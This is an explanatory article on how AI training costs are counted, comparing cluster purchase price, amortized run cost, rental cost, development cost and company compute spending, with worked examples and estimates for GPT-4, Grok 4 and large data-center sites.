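# Cluster price, training run cost and company spending: what AI cost forecasts count

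## What "the cost of a training run" can mean

Forecasts of artificial intelligence often put a price on future models, such as "a $100 billion training run", but that phrase can mean several things. It can mean that the computers for the job will cost $100 billion to buy. It can also mean that training a single model will use up $100 billion worth of those computers' working life, in which case the computers themselves must cost much more, perhaps over a trillion dollars. The figure might also cover all the experiments that lead up to a model, or a company's whole construction budget for a year. Fortune (2024) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested there might be "a $10 billion model" by 2025, a phrase that fits nearly all of these meanings.

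### Runs, clusters and their owners

A training run is one continuous computation that produces a model. The model starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful values, and the computation repeatedly adjusts them as it processes large amounts of text, images or other data. Researchers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

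No single chip could do that much arithmetic in a useful time. In late 2024, Dario Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that the main stage of training took tens of thousands of chips, often for months. The chips have to exchange results throughout, so a fast network connects the servers that hold them. A cluster is a set of chips, servers and network equipment linked so that they can all work on one training run.

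Developers do many training runs before they release a model. Some runs test ideas at small scale, some fail, and some, which engineers call "derisking runs", prepare for a large run. The "final run" produces the model that the company releases.

The company that trains a model doesn't always own the cluster. OpenAI owned hardly any computing hardware in 2024, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of its computing bill. Microsoft owned the data centers, and OpenAI paid to use them. But Google trains on chips it designs, in its own data centers. So the purchase price of a cluster may appear in the developer's accounts or in a cloud company's. If a cloud company owns the cluster, the developer's accounts show only what it was charged for using it.

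A cluster also remains usable after a training run ends. Its owner can use the chips for the next run, for experiments, or for inference, which means answering customers' requests with the finished model. The chips do lose value because newer ones do more for the same money, as *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) explains. The buyer pays at the start for several years of computing, and a run uses a few months of it. The cost of the run can therefore mean the whole payment or only the run's share of it, and the first figure is much larger.

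### The price of a cluster and the cost of a run

Cluster capital cost is the up-front price of buying and installing a cluster. Cottier and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the price of a chip by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. A cluster of $20,000 chips therefore costs about $40,000 per chip.

Their estimate leaves out the building, cooling and power supply, which add substantially to the cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers make up only 60% of the total cost of ownership, which combines up-front and running costs. A cluster price is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes buildings and power supply.

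Cluster capital cost is the relevant figure for judging who can afford to compete and how much money they stand to lose. It is also the plain meaning of "a $100 billion cluster". Press reports attributed a plan for such a cluster to OpenAI and Microsoft, and the plan came up in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Patel's interview with the former OpenAI researcher.

To make the other sums easier to compare, suppose a company buys a cluster for $10 billion, not counting buildings and power supply, and expects to use it for four years. At $40,000 a chip, the cluster holds 250,000 chips. This scale is realistic. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, puts the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at three to five billion dollars. Epoch AI's estimate for the Anthropic–Amazon data center at New Carlisle is $35 billion.

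The company now trains one model on the whole cluster for three months. The amortized run cost is the part of the cluster's price charged to that run, according to how much of the hardware's useful life the run takes, plus energy:

amortized run cost = cluster price × share of the cluster used × (run length ÷ useful life) + energy

For the invented cluster, the first part is $10 billion × 1 × (0.25 years ÷ 4 years), or $625 million before energy. The run takes one sixteenth of the cluster's life, so its cost includes one sixteenth of the cluster's price. That figure would be about $313 million if the run used only half the chips, or $1.25 billion if it used all of them for six months.

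Energy makes up only about 8% of the run's cost. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives 130 to 180 megawatts of grid supply for 100,000 chips, so 250,000 chips would draw around 400 megawatts, or nearly 900 million kilowatt-hours over three months. At an assumed six cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs a little over $50 million and brings the total to roughly $680 million. The energy share is close to the 9% average that Cottier and colleagues found for real frontier models, which in their study are models among the ten largest by training computation at release.

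The useful life in the formula is an assumption, and people who own or study this hardware disagree about it. The formula also spreads the price evenly over the years, whereas Cottier and colleagues let a chip's value fall as fast as newer chips improve. The formula still suits someone asking whether a model can earn back what its training used up, since the same cluster will go on to do other work that should be charged its own share.

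Cottier and colleagues found purchase prices ten to a hundred times as high as amortized costs, depending on the run. In the invented case, the purchase price is sixteen times the amortized cost, excluding energy. At that ratio, if "a $100 billion training run" refers to the price of the cluster, a three-month run on it costs $6.25 billion. If it refers to the amortized cost, the cluster costs $1.6 trillion. A table in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the two sums separately for seven generations of models, some past and some predicted. In each generation, the cluster is one tenfold price band above the run, so a run in the $100 billion band is paired with a cluster costing more than a trillion dollars.

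Rental cost is what the same work would cost at cloud prices. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), so the rental cost is the number of chip-hours times the hourly price. The invented run uses 250,000 chips for about 2,190 hours, or about 550 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, which Epoch AI treats as the general market rate for Nvidia's H100 chip, the run would cost $1.1 billion.

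That is well above the $680 million of the amortized count. The hourly price includes energy and network equipment, as Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) point out in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, but it also has to cover the provider's buildings and profit. Across the models they studied, rental prices gave figures about twice as high on average. They warn that the method overstates the cost for a developer that owns its hardware. But the rental price is the relevant one for someone without a cluster who wants to know what a given run would cost. It is also easier to find, since cloud companies publish their prices and most developers do not publish their costs.

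The sums so far leave out the work before the final run. Development cost covers experiments, failed runs, the final run, data and staff. Cottier and colleagues used evidence from a few older models to estimate that development as a whole takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. For the invented model, that would mean hardware costs of $750 million to $2.5 billion, before energy, data or salaries. In the four cases they examined closely, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost when company shares were counted as pay, though that total excluded data purchases.

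More recent evidence on computing alone points to the upper part of the range. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* draws on documents that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they went public in January 2026. If the final run is a minority of the computing, the multiplier must be above two. The comparison covers only three companies, which is a weak basis for a general rule. Whatever the multiplier, development cost is the relevant figure for creating a new model, as opposed to repeating a run whose recipe is already known.

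### What a company spends and promises

The remaining sums cover a whole company rather than any one model. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends in a year on long-lived assets. *A Survey of End-to-End Modeling for Distributed DNN Training* (2025) counts computing hardware, buildings, power delivery, networking and cooling as capex. Electricity and other running costs are operating expenditure.

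If the owner of the invented cluster builds two in the same year, its capex is $20 billion, excluding buildings. A three-month run on either cluster still costs $625 million before energy. Capex is the right figure for forecasting demand for chips, construction and power, and for an investor tracking cash spending, but it is a very loose measure of training costs. Epoch AI says AI capex is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and thinks that most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to the leading model developers.

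Compute expense is what a company records in a period for the computing it used, whether it rented the hardware or owned it. A renter records its rent, while an owner spreads the purchase price over the hardware's useful life. Two clusters that cost $10 billion each and last four years therefore produce an expense of $5 billion in each full year of use, plus energy. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute expense in 2024 was about $5 billion for research and training and $1.8 billion for inference, although the company bought almost no hardware. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that it expected to spend about $50 billion on computing that year, according to Sina's Chinese news report *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026). Such totals help to judge whether a company's income covers its computing, but they don't measure the cost of a single model because they combine every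 training run and experiment with the computing that serves customers.

A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years. Suppose that instead of buying the invented cluster, a developer signs a contract to rent all 250,000 chips for four years at $2 per chip per hour, a commitment of about $17.5 billion. Its compute expense will be about $4.4 billion a year, and its own capex on the cluster will be zero, since the $10 billion purchase appears in the cloud company's accounts. An announcement of the deal would probably give the $17.5 billion figure, which a careless reader could mistake for money already spent or for the cost of a model.

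The size of the commitment matters to a developer because the developer has to sign before it knows what it will earn. Amodei said that building or reserving a data center takes one to two years (Fortune, 2026). If Anthropic bought computing power expecting $1 trillion in revenue and then took in $800 billion, he said, nothing could keep it from going bankrupt.

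## The case for counting only the hardware time a run uses

xAI trained Grok 4 at Colossus, its computing site in Memphis, and the chips outlived the job. Epoch AI now lists a competitor, Anthropic, as the user of Colossus 1, while SpaceXAI, the former xAI, remains the owner. Someone who gives the full price of that cluster as the cost of Grok 4 has nothing left to charge to whatever Anthropic does with the same chips.

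The central argument for amortized run cost is that a model's training cost should include only the part of the hardware's life that the training used up. Costs counted this way also add up correctly. Suppose a cluster spends its whole life on forty equal runs. Counting a fortieth of the cluster's price for each run gives a total equal to that price, whereas counting the full price for each run gives a total forty times what the company paid.

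This overcounting can get worse as clusters grow. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI needed for the original. Each run would occupy the site for only about 31 hours, so counting the site's full price as the cost of one run would greatly overstate it.

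Judging whether a model paid for itself also requires knowing that model's own cost. Epoch AI tried to work out whether GPT-5 did, starting from the roughly $6 billion that OpenAI took in between August and December 2025, when GPT-5 was its flagship. Almost any model would look like a loss if it were charged the full price of chips that will also train its successors.

### From chip-hours to dollars

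Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* defined the hardware cost of a run as the portion of the hardware's up-front price spent on that run. Cottier and colleagues later turned this definition into a procedure that works for many models, including some whose developers have never published a cost.

The procedure starts with chip-hours. If a developer discloses neither the number of chips nor the length of the run, a researcher can estimate chip-hours by dividing the run's total FLOP by the rate at which each chip actually did arithmetic. That rate is well below the advertised peak because chips spend time waiting for memory and the network. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its model database, gives 30% to 50% of peak as typical for large runs.

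Cottier and colleagues next priced the hardware, using the earliest price they could find for the chip or for a whole server. Where they had only a chip price, they multiplied it by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server. That multiplier is the average of the ratios for three generations of Nvidia chips (1.54, 1.69 and 1.66). They then added 23% for networking, based on Nvidia's reference design for a large cluster of H100 chips. In that design, the equipment that links servers makes up about 19% of the total price and the servers make up the other 81%, and 19 is about 23% of 81. A hardware expert they consulted put the networking share at 10% to 20% for clusters of the older A100 chip, so 19% is near the top of that range.

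The third step is to write down the value of the hardware as newer chips improve. Cottier and colleagues take the performance per dollar of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, to rise by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 38%. A chip's value therefore falls by about 28% a year:

value at the start of the run = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

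The run then bears the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts:

hardware cost of the run ≈ value at the start × 0.32 × length of the run in years

The 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. Using it replaces the exact curve with a straight line, which lets the researchers work from chip-hours when they don't know how long a run took. This slightly overstates the cost. The straight line assigns 32% of the starting value to a year-long run, compared with 28% on the exact curve, but the difference is trivial for a run of a few months.

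The calculation leaves out broken chips because Nvidia repairs or replaces them under warranty. As a check, Cottier and colleagues cite the training of BLOOM, an open language model, on 384 A100 chips, where one or two chips failed each week. Even if every failure had destroyed a chip, the expected lifetime of a chip would have been 3.7 years.

The last part of the estimate is the cost of energy. Energy use is the chip-hours multiplied by the server's rated power per chip and by the fraction of that power the hardware actually draws, which is about 75% for graphics processors and 43% for TPUs, Google's own chips. The estimate then adds 10% to 25% for cooling and power distribution, and applies the industrial electricity price for the year.

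The study's inputs allow a rough reconstruction of its GPT-4 estimate. Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price of the cluster at $800 million. OpenAI reportedly used A100 chips, which Nvidia released in May 2020, and the study allows 90 days for delivery, so the write-down starts in August 2020. OpenAI finished the run in August 2022. If it took 95 days, it began in May, when the chips had been available for 1.75 years. The cluster's value by then was $800 million ÷ 10^(0.14 × 1.75), or $455 million. The hardware cost for the 0.26-year run was therefore $455 million × 0.32 × 0.26, or $38 million. With energy at its average share of 9%, the total is about $42 million, close to the $40 million the study reports.

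The calculation also has a weak point: it assigns GPT-4 none of the $345 million in value that the cluster had lost by the start of the run. This is fair if the chips spent those 21 months on other work, but less fair if the owner bought them new in early 2022, unless their price had fallen as fast as the formula implies. The price seems to have fallen more slowly. Cottier and colleagues list an A100 at $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, a fall of 17%, while the formula writes off 43%. With the smaller write-down, GPT-4's hardware cost would be about $55 million, a sizeable correction but well within the study's margin of error.

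### Growth since 2016 and the billion-dollar projection

Cottier and colleagues applied the method to 45 frontier models, the latest from December 2023. The cost of the final run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (95% confidence interval: 2.0 to 3.1), doubling about every nine months. The growth rate was similar when they selected the top three, five or twenty models at each date instead of the top ten.

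In 2017, the most expensive run in the data was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, at $600,000. GPT-4 later cost $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. Gemini Ultra cost less even though it took more computation, partly because Google makes its own chips and avoids Nvidia's markup, and partly because the study valued those chips at less than half their original value. Google had announced them about two years before the run.

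These individual estimates are imprecise. The 90% range runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on graphics processors, and from 0.2 to 5 times for models trained on Google's chips. GPT-4 may therefore have cost anywhere from $12 million to $160 million, and Gemini Ultra from $6 million to $150 million, so it isn't possible to tell from these estimates which cost more.

Cottier and colleagues attracted attention by projecting that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cost of $40 million in 2023, multiplied by 2.4 each year, reaches $1.3 billion in 2027. The low end of the growth rate's confidence interval gives $640 million for that year, and the high end gives $3.7 billion. They thought costs might pass a billion dollars sooner, since both rental prices and press reports suggested that their estimates were too low. In their 2024 summary they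 concluded that frontier training would soon be too expensive for all but the best-funded organizations.

### What the same runs would cost to rent

To estimate rental costs, Cottier and colleagues matched each model with the cloud provider its developer most likely used, such as Microsoft for OpenAI, and with the historical price nearest to the date when the developer would have obtained the hardware. By default they used the price for a three-year commitment, even though most runs last months at most. Quotes from several providers had shown that real prices could be well below the public list, and the three-year rate seemed the closest match.

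These figures are about twice the amortized ones, partly because they include the provider's markup. They grew 2.6 times a year, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.2, which was not significantly different statistically from the 2.4 times a year for the amortized figures.

The similarity is expected because both methods multiply the same chip-hours by a price, and most of the growth comes from the rising amount of computation. If the rental price stays at about twice the amortized price, using it roughly doubles every model's estimated cost but doesn't change the growth rate. Costs double in about nine months, so the choice between the two methods shifts the date of the first billion-dollar run by less than a year.

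The methods use the same chip-hours, so their agreement supports the prices and the growth rate of those prices but does not test the chip-hours. To check those, Cottier and colleagues used two models with some disclosed costs. Meta's training log for OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, lists 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortized method $700,000. For BLOOM, the project's budget and the final run's share of its energy use imply about $1.2 million, compared with a rental estimate of $2 million and an amortized estimate of $800,000 to $900,000. The amortized figure was too low both times. Two small models are a weak test, though, and BLOOM's developers described their costs in terms of cloud prices, which would favor the rental method.

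### The most expensive runs on record in late 2026

The 2024 figures are now history. Epoch AI continues to publish amortized costs for large models, and the five highest as of December 2026, in 2023 dollars, are these:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training computation (FLOP) | Amortized run cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million |
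| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million |

Grok 4 cost ten times as much to train as the next model on the list. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the run used 246 million H100-hours, which would cost $490 million to rent at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. It got the same figure by depreciating the purchased hardware over the length of the run and adding the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The twofold gap between renting and owning disappeared, probably because Epoch AI used a competitive market rate for the H100 rather than a large cloud provider's list price. Both results again depend on one count of chip-hours, which Epoch AI derived from details about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up. Epoch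 AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

If costs had grown 2.4 times a year from GPT-4 onward, the leading run of July 2025 would have cost about $305 million. Grok 4 cost well above that, and the rise from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was about three times a year. Epoch AI's publications give several growth rates. Its table of run costs still appears with the 2.4 figure. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a rate equivalent to 2.8 times a year, and *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026), a dashboard last updated in November, gives 3.5. The 3.5 figure fits best with the dashboard's other numbers. Training computation grows fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 49%, which implies that costs grow about 3.4 times a year (5 divided by 1.49).

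If the cost of the largest run had grown 2.4 to 3.5 times a year from Grok 4's $500 million, it would have passed $1 billion in the first months of 2026 and reached $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion by December. No such run appears in the public data. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record training cost in Epoch AI's database month by month, and in July 2026 it was still only about ten times the cost of GPT-4.

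A lack of disclosure explains at least part of this. Epoch AI's cost table has only one entry released after August 2024, Grok 4 itself, and no Claude models. In a list of very large models, Epoch AI estimates Claude Opus 4's training compute at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it labels the number speculative and bases it largely on comparison with other models. Run costs also don't rise with every release. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's because it chose to expand post-training, which refines a model after its main training.

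Company spending gives an indirect hint of what single runs cost. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took about $500 million of the nearly $7 billion that OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. At the same share, the $50 billion that Greg Brockman expected OpenAI to spend in 2026 would include more than $3.5 billion for final runs. That sum would be split among several models, and the share may well have changed. Still, it would be surprising if no developer had yet completed a billion-dollar run.

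### Guessed inputs and missing costs

Chip counts are the most obvious gap in the evidence. Cottier and colleagues treat their chip-hour figures as accurate to within a factor of three, which may be optimistic for GPT-4. Epoch AI gives its GPT-4 entry as an example of a speculative estimate, because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. That label allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction. Cottier and colleagues reply that the growth rate is much more secure than any single cost. This is a good reply to errors in individual models, because costs growing 2.4 times a year rise more than four hundredfold over seven years, and a threefold error in one model hardly changes that trend. But it would fail if the errors also had a trend, for instance if developers became more secretive and researchers then guessed too low for the newest models.

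Google's chips are harder to price because Google has never sold the ones in the study. Cottier and colleagues made a low estimate from manufacturing costs and a high one from the price of a graphics processor with the same performance, then took the geometric mean. For the fourth generation, the kind used for Gemini Ultra, the estimates were about $2,200 and $12,100 per chip, and the mean was about $5,200. When they left out every model whose cost depended on such an estimate, only 23 of the 45 remained, and growth rose to 2.9 times a year, a statistically significant change. The headline rate of 2.4 therefore depends on estimated chip prices for nearly half the sample. At 2.9, the 2027 projection would be $2.8 billion instead of $1.3 billion, and the higher rate is also closer to what has happened since.

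The write-down rate has only a modest effect on estimated costs. When Cottier and colleagues replaced their rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year with 0.10, costs fell by 15% on average, and with 0.18 they rose by 10%. A rate of 0.30 raised them by 30%. None of these changes had a significant effect on the growth rate. A faster write-down makes the hardware worth less when the run begins, but the run then uses up a larger fraction of the remaining value, so the two effects partly cancel. The dashboard's latest figure for chip progress, 0.17, is within the range they tested.

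The method covers one run and excludes the experiments and failed attempts before it. Cottier and colleagues estimated development cost for four models, but they considered the evidence too limited to make that broader count their default. The method also excludes the cost of training data and buildings, and the interest on money borrowed to buy the hardware.

Idle time is another difficulty, because the costs of forty runs add up to the price of the cluster only if the cluster is always busy. An owner whose chips are idle half the time must recover the whole price from the other half, so each hour of use costs about twice what the formula gives. Developers with more work than chips can ignore this. For a company that has built ahead of demand, the amortized figure is too low, by an amount that depends on how much the company uses the cluster in later years.

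## The case for counting the price of the whole cluster

A company with $680 million could cover the amortized cost of the three-month run in the earlier example, but it could not carry out the run. After setting aside money for electricity, it could buy about 15,600 of the 250,000 chips, which would take four years to do the same arithmetic. By then the chips would have reached the end of their assumed useful life, and the model would be far out of date.

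The main argument for counting the full price is that somebody must secure the whole cluster before a frontier run can start. The run needs all the chips at once because it has to finish while its result is still worth having. The commitment also comes early. Among the sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power capacity ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Cottier and colleagues prefer amortized cost for most purposes, but they agree that the purchase price is a better guide to how much capital a newcomer needs and how financially risky it is to develop a model.

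### The hardware behind GPT-4

Cottier and colleagues made 40 estimates of the purchase price of the hardware for frontier models. The price grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (90% confidence interval: 2.1 to 3.0), about as fast as amortized cost.

A purchase price is often easier to estimate than an amortized cost, because it depends on the number of chips and their price but not on how long the run lasted. For models trained on graphics processors, Cottier and colleagues consider their estimates of purchase price accurate to within a factor of two, and their estimates of amortized cost to within a factor of three or four. This difference in accuracy nearly disappears for Google's chips, which have no sale price.

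The figures for GPT-4, $800 million for the hardware and $40 million for the run, differ twentyfold for two reasons. The A100 chips were no longer new when the run began, so the cluster's estimated value had already fallen by a factor of 1.8. The run then used up a twelfth of the remaining value. Together, these factors make the hardware price about 21 times the amortized cost of the run, and adding energy to that cost lowers the ratio to about 20.

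The ratio would have been different for another run on the same cluster. If GPT-4's run had started on new chips, it would have used up $67 million of their value, or a twelfth of the purchase price. A 33-day run, the median length in the data, on two-year-old chips would have used up only about 1/65 of the purchase price. So the ratio depends on the age of the chips and the length of the run, neither of which changes how much the owner had to pay for the cluster.

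The $800 million may itself be a little high. At the A100's lower price in 2022, the hardware would have cost about $670 million.

### An argument against subtracting resale value

One analyst went further in 2023 and counted the purchase price as part of the model's cost. A frontier model's cost was defined as the price of all the hardware its developer needs for the run, plus staff, energy and other running costs during development. By this definition, GPT-4 cost about half a billion dollars. Renting the hardware for the final run alone would have cost about $60 million, but only at the rates cloud companies offer customers who commit for years.

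The half-billion figure and the $800 million figure are cost estimates for nearly the same cluster. The 2023 estimate assumes 25,000 A100s at $15,000 each, or $375 million, and takes chips to be 70% of the hardware cost, for a total of about $540 million. Cottier and colleagues add much more for servers and networking, and with their markups a cluster of the same 25,000 chips would cost about $760 million.

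Some of the support for the half-billion figure comes from a company's annual spending. According to leaked projections, OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022. But OpenAI used Microsoft's hardware, so this was a year's compute expense, not the price of a cluster. Although the two figures are close, the projection is weak evidence for the cluster's price.

The analyst chose not to subtract what the hardware is still worth after the run, as someone calculating amortized cost would, for two reasons. Depreciation is very hard to calculate when the market changes so fast, and a chip's resale value probably depends on whether frontier models make money. If the models are unprofitable, other companies won't want the chips either, and the owner will have to sell when prices are low.

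Rental prices since then support the first reason. The H100 came out in September 2022, and the write-down formula of Cottier and colleagues would leave it with 28% of its original value after four years. Yet 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the chip's rent had risen 22% in a month, to $3.28 an hour, apparently because companies couldn't get enough newer chips. Epoch AI had used a market rate of around $2 an hour for Grok 4's run. By mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised rate was $3.53.

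Rents are only an indirect guide to resale value, because a buyer will pay more for an old chip only if the high rent seems likely to last. But anyone who assumed a smooth yearly decline would have badly misjudged this market.

That doesn't justify ignoring resale value, though. If old chips hold their value better than the formula assumes, there is more value left to subtract after the run. The uncertainty is also small compared with a twentyfold gap, since even the extreme write-down rate that Cottier and colleagues tested raised amortized costs by only 30% on average.

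The second reason has been only partly tested. Demand for AI has been strong and old chips have commanded high rents, which fits the argument, but there has been no slump to show whether models and chips would lose value together. The value of the chips also depends on the industry as a whole rather than on any single model. If one developer's model disappoints while the rest of the industry prospers, the owner can let others use the chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a record of SpaceXAI's newer site in Memphis, lists Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users alongside the owner. An owner can lose at most the full price of the hardware, and only a general collapse in demand for AI computing would cause a loss that large.

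### What the largest clusters cost

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assembled data on about 500 clusters and found that the hardware cost of the leading ones grew by a factor of 1.9 a year between 2019 and early 2025. The most powerful cluster in 2019 was Summit, a US government machine that cost about $200 million. In March 2025 the most powerful was xAI's first Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and cost an estimated $7 billion.

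These prices, in 2025 dollars, cover chips, servers and network equipment, but not buildings, electricity or maintenance. Where owners had published no price, Pilz and colleagues used the same markups as Cottier and colleagues and then took off 15%, because large buyers often negotiate discounts. They expect the true hardware cost to be within a factor of three of their estimate 90% of the time.

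Pilz and colleagues' growth rate of 1.9 times a year is lower than the 2.4 that Cottier and colleagues found for amortized cost. Longer runs can explain this, because a run that occupies a cluster for more months uses up more of its value. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that frontier runs lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year, and 1.9 times 1.4 is about 2.7, which is more than 2.4. They also mention rising staff costs, but those can't contribute to the difference, because the 2.4 figure covers only hardware and energy. Their rate is also below the 2.5 for purchase prices, perhaps because their sample includes government supercomputers, whose performance grew more slowly than that of company-owned ones.

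If the trend continued, the leading cluster's hardware would cost $14 billion in June 2026, $25 billion a year later and $200 billion in 2030. A data center to hold the 2030 cluster would add about $90 billion.

Companies have moved faster than the trend so far. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had a capital cost of $9.1 billion in October 2025, $18.6 billion in April 2026 and $35.8 billion in June 2026. These figures include the buildings, which the trend leaves out. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a site with one gigawatt of IT power (the power capacity for the computing equipment) at $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for the facility, land and utility works. At that ratio, the hardware at Colossus 2 cost about $24.6 billion in June 2026, almost what the trend predicted for June 2027.

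The table applies the same split to other sites. The GPT-4 figure comes from Cottier and colleagues, the first Colossus figure from Pilz and colleagues, and the full prices of New Carlisle, Abilene and Horinger from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

| Cluster or site | Date | Hardware only | With buildings and land |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's cluster | 2022 | $0.8 billion | no estimate |
| Colossus, xAI | March 2025 | $7 billion | about $10 billion |
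| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | June 2026 | $24.6 billion | $35.8 billion |
| New Carlisle, Anthropic and Amazon | October 2026 | $27.0 billion | $39.3 billion |
| Stargate Abilene, OpenAI | November 2026 | $21.4 billion | $31.2 billion |
| Horinger, Huawei | November 2026 | $4.4 billion | $6.4 billion |

The recent prices are less independent than they look. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, permits and company statements, then applies the same cost per watt whatever chips the site contains. Any error in the power estimate therefore produces a proportional error in the price. The Horinger figure also assumes that Huawei's chips cost as much per watt as American ones. All of these figures represent the capital needed to fund a site, some of which the owner may have borrowed and not yet repaid.

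A price per gigawatt depends on which equipment's power is counted. Epoch AI's 2025 figure of $44 billion per gigawatt is nearly the same price as today's $38 billion. The older figure counts only the servers' power, while today's uses IT power, which is about 14% larger because it includes other computing equipment. Dividing by the power of the whole facility, including cooling, gives about $30 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates $41 billion for a one-gigawatt campus, with about two-thirds going to computing equipment.

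The hardware cost of Colossus 2 in June 2026 was 3.5 times that of the first Colossus 15 months earlier, a growth rate of 2.7 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year. At a constant cost per watt, the record price rises at the same rate. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate of Colossus 2's power to 1,246 megawatts, which would put the site's price at about $47 billion. It had projected $58 billion for early 2027.

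No site is yet close to $100 billion. In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater would cost more than that when completed. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Fairwater Wisconsin, which is planned to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $86 billion, including buildings.

These are the prices of staying at the frontier, and reproducing an old model takes far less capital. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts Stargate Abilene at more than 250 times the computing power of GPT-4's cluster, for about 27 times the hardware cost. At Abilene's prices, a cluster as powerful as GPT-4's would cost under $90 million.

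The price of the largest site can also overstate what a frontier run requires. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the performance needed for the largest known training runs. Epoch AI warns that a data center may run many jobs at once or serve several users. The barrier to entry is the price of the chips a run needs, which was $800 million for GPT-4. The price of a whole campus may be several times higher.

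### Whether renting removes the barrier

A developer can rent a cluster from another company instead of buying one, and several of the largest sites work this way. Epoch AI lists Amazon as the owner at New Carlisle, which serves Anthropic, and Oracle as the owner at Abilene. Oracle also owns the chips at a site still under construction, described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. If the developer pays only for the months it needs, another company has to cover the purchase price.

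How much renting lowers the barrier depends on the length of the contract. The $60 million rent for GPT-4's run assumes a long-term rate. A customer who had to rent all 25,000 chips at that rate for three years, rather than for the 95 days of the run, would owe about $690 million, nearly as much as the hardware cost to buy. That is why the 2023 analyst compared long rentals to mortgages. But the quotes that Cottier and colleagues collected are some evidence that a shorter commitment need not cost much more per hour.

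Rents for Nvidia's B200 chip give a more recent comparison. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) describes data on one-year and two-year contracts and on spot access, which is short-term use without a fixed commitment. The hardware for the first stage of Colossus 2, which had about 110,000 chips of this generation, cost about $6.2 billion. 정 gives a B200 rent of $6.75 an hour for September 2026. At that rate, renting 110,000 chips would cost $1.6 billion for three months, $6.5 billion for one year and $13 billion for two.

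A customer of that size would expect a discount, and a shortage had pushed up September's rents. Still, a one-year contract could commit the renter to paying roughly the purchase price of the hardware. The three-month rental would require much less money, but the developer would have to find an owner with 110,000 linked chips free at the right time and no customer willing to stay longer. Owners have good reason to want long contracts because dependence on a few tenants is, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, one of the main risks for investors in data centers.

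The terms of the largest deals are harder to establish. Epoch AI notes that rental arrangements for individual sites are often secret, and Van Nieuwerburgh finds that leases and joint ventures can hide obligations that fall due only in certain circumstances. Developers can sometimes withdraw from planned capacity, as OpenAI did from an expansion at Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. A developer's announced plans may therefore cost more than it would have to pay if its models failed.

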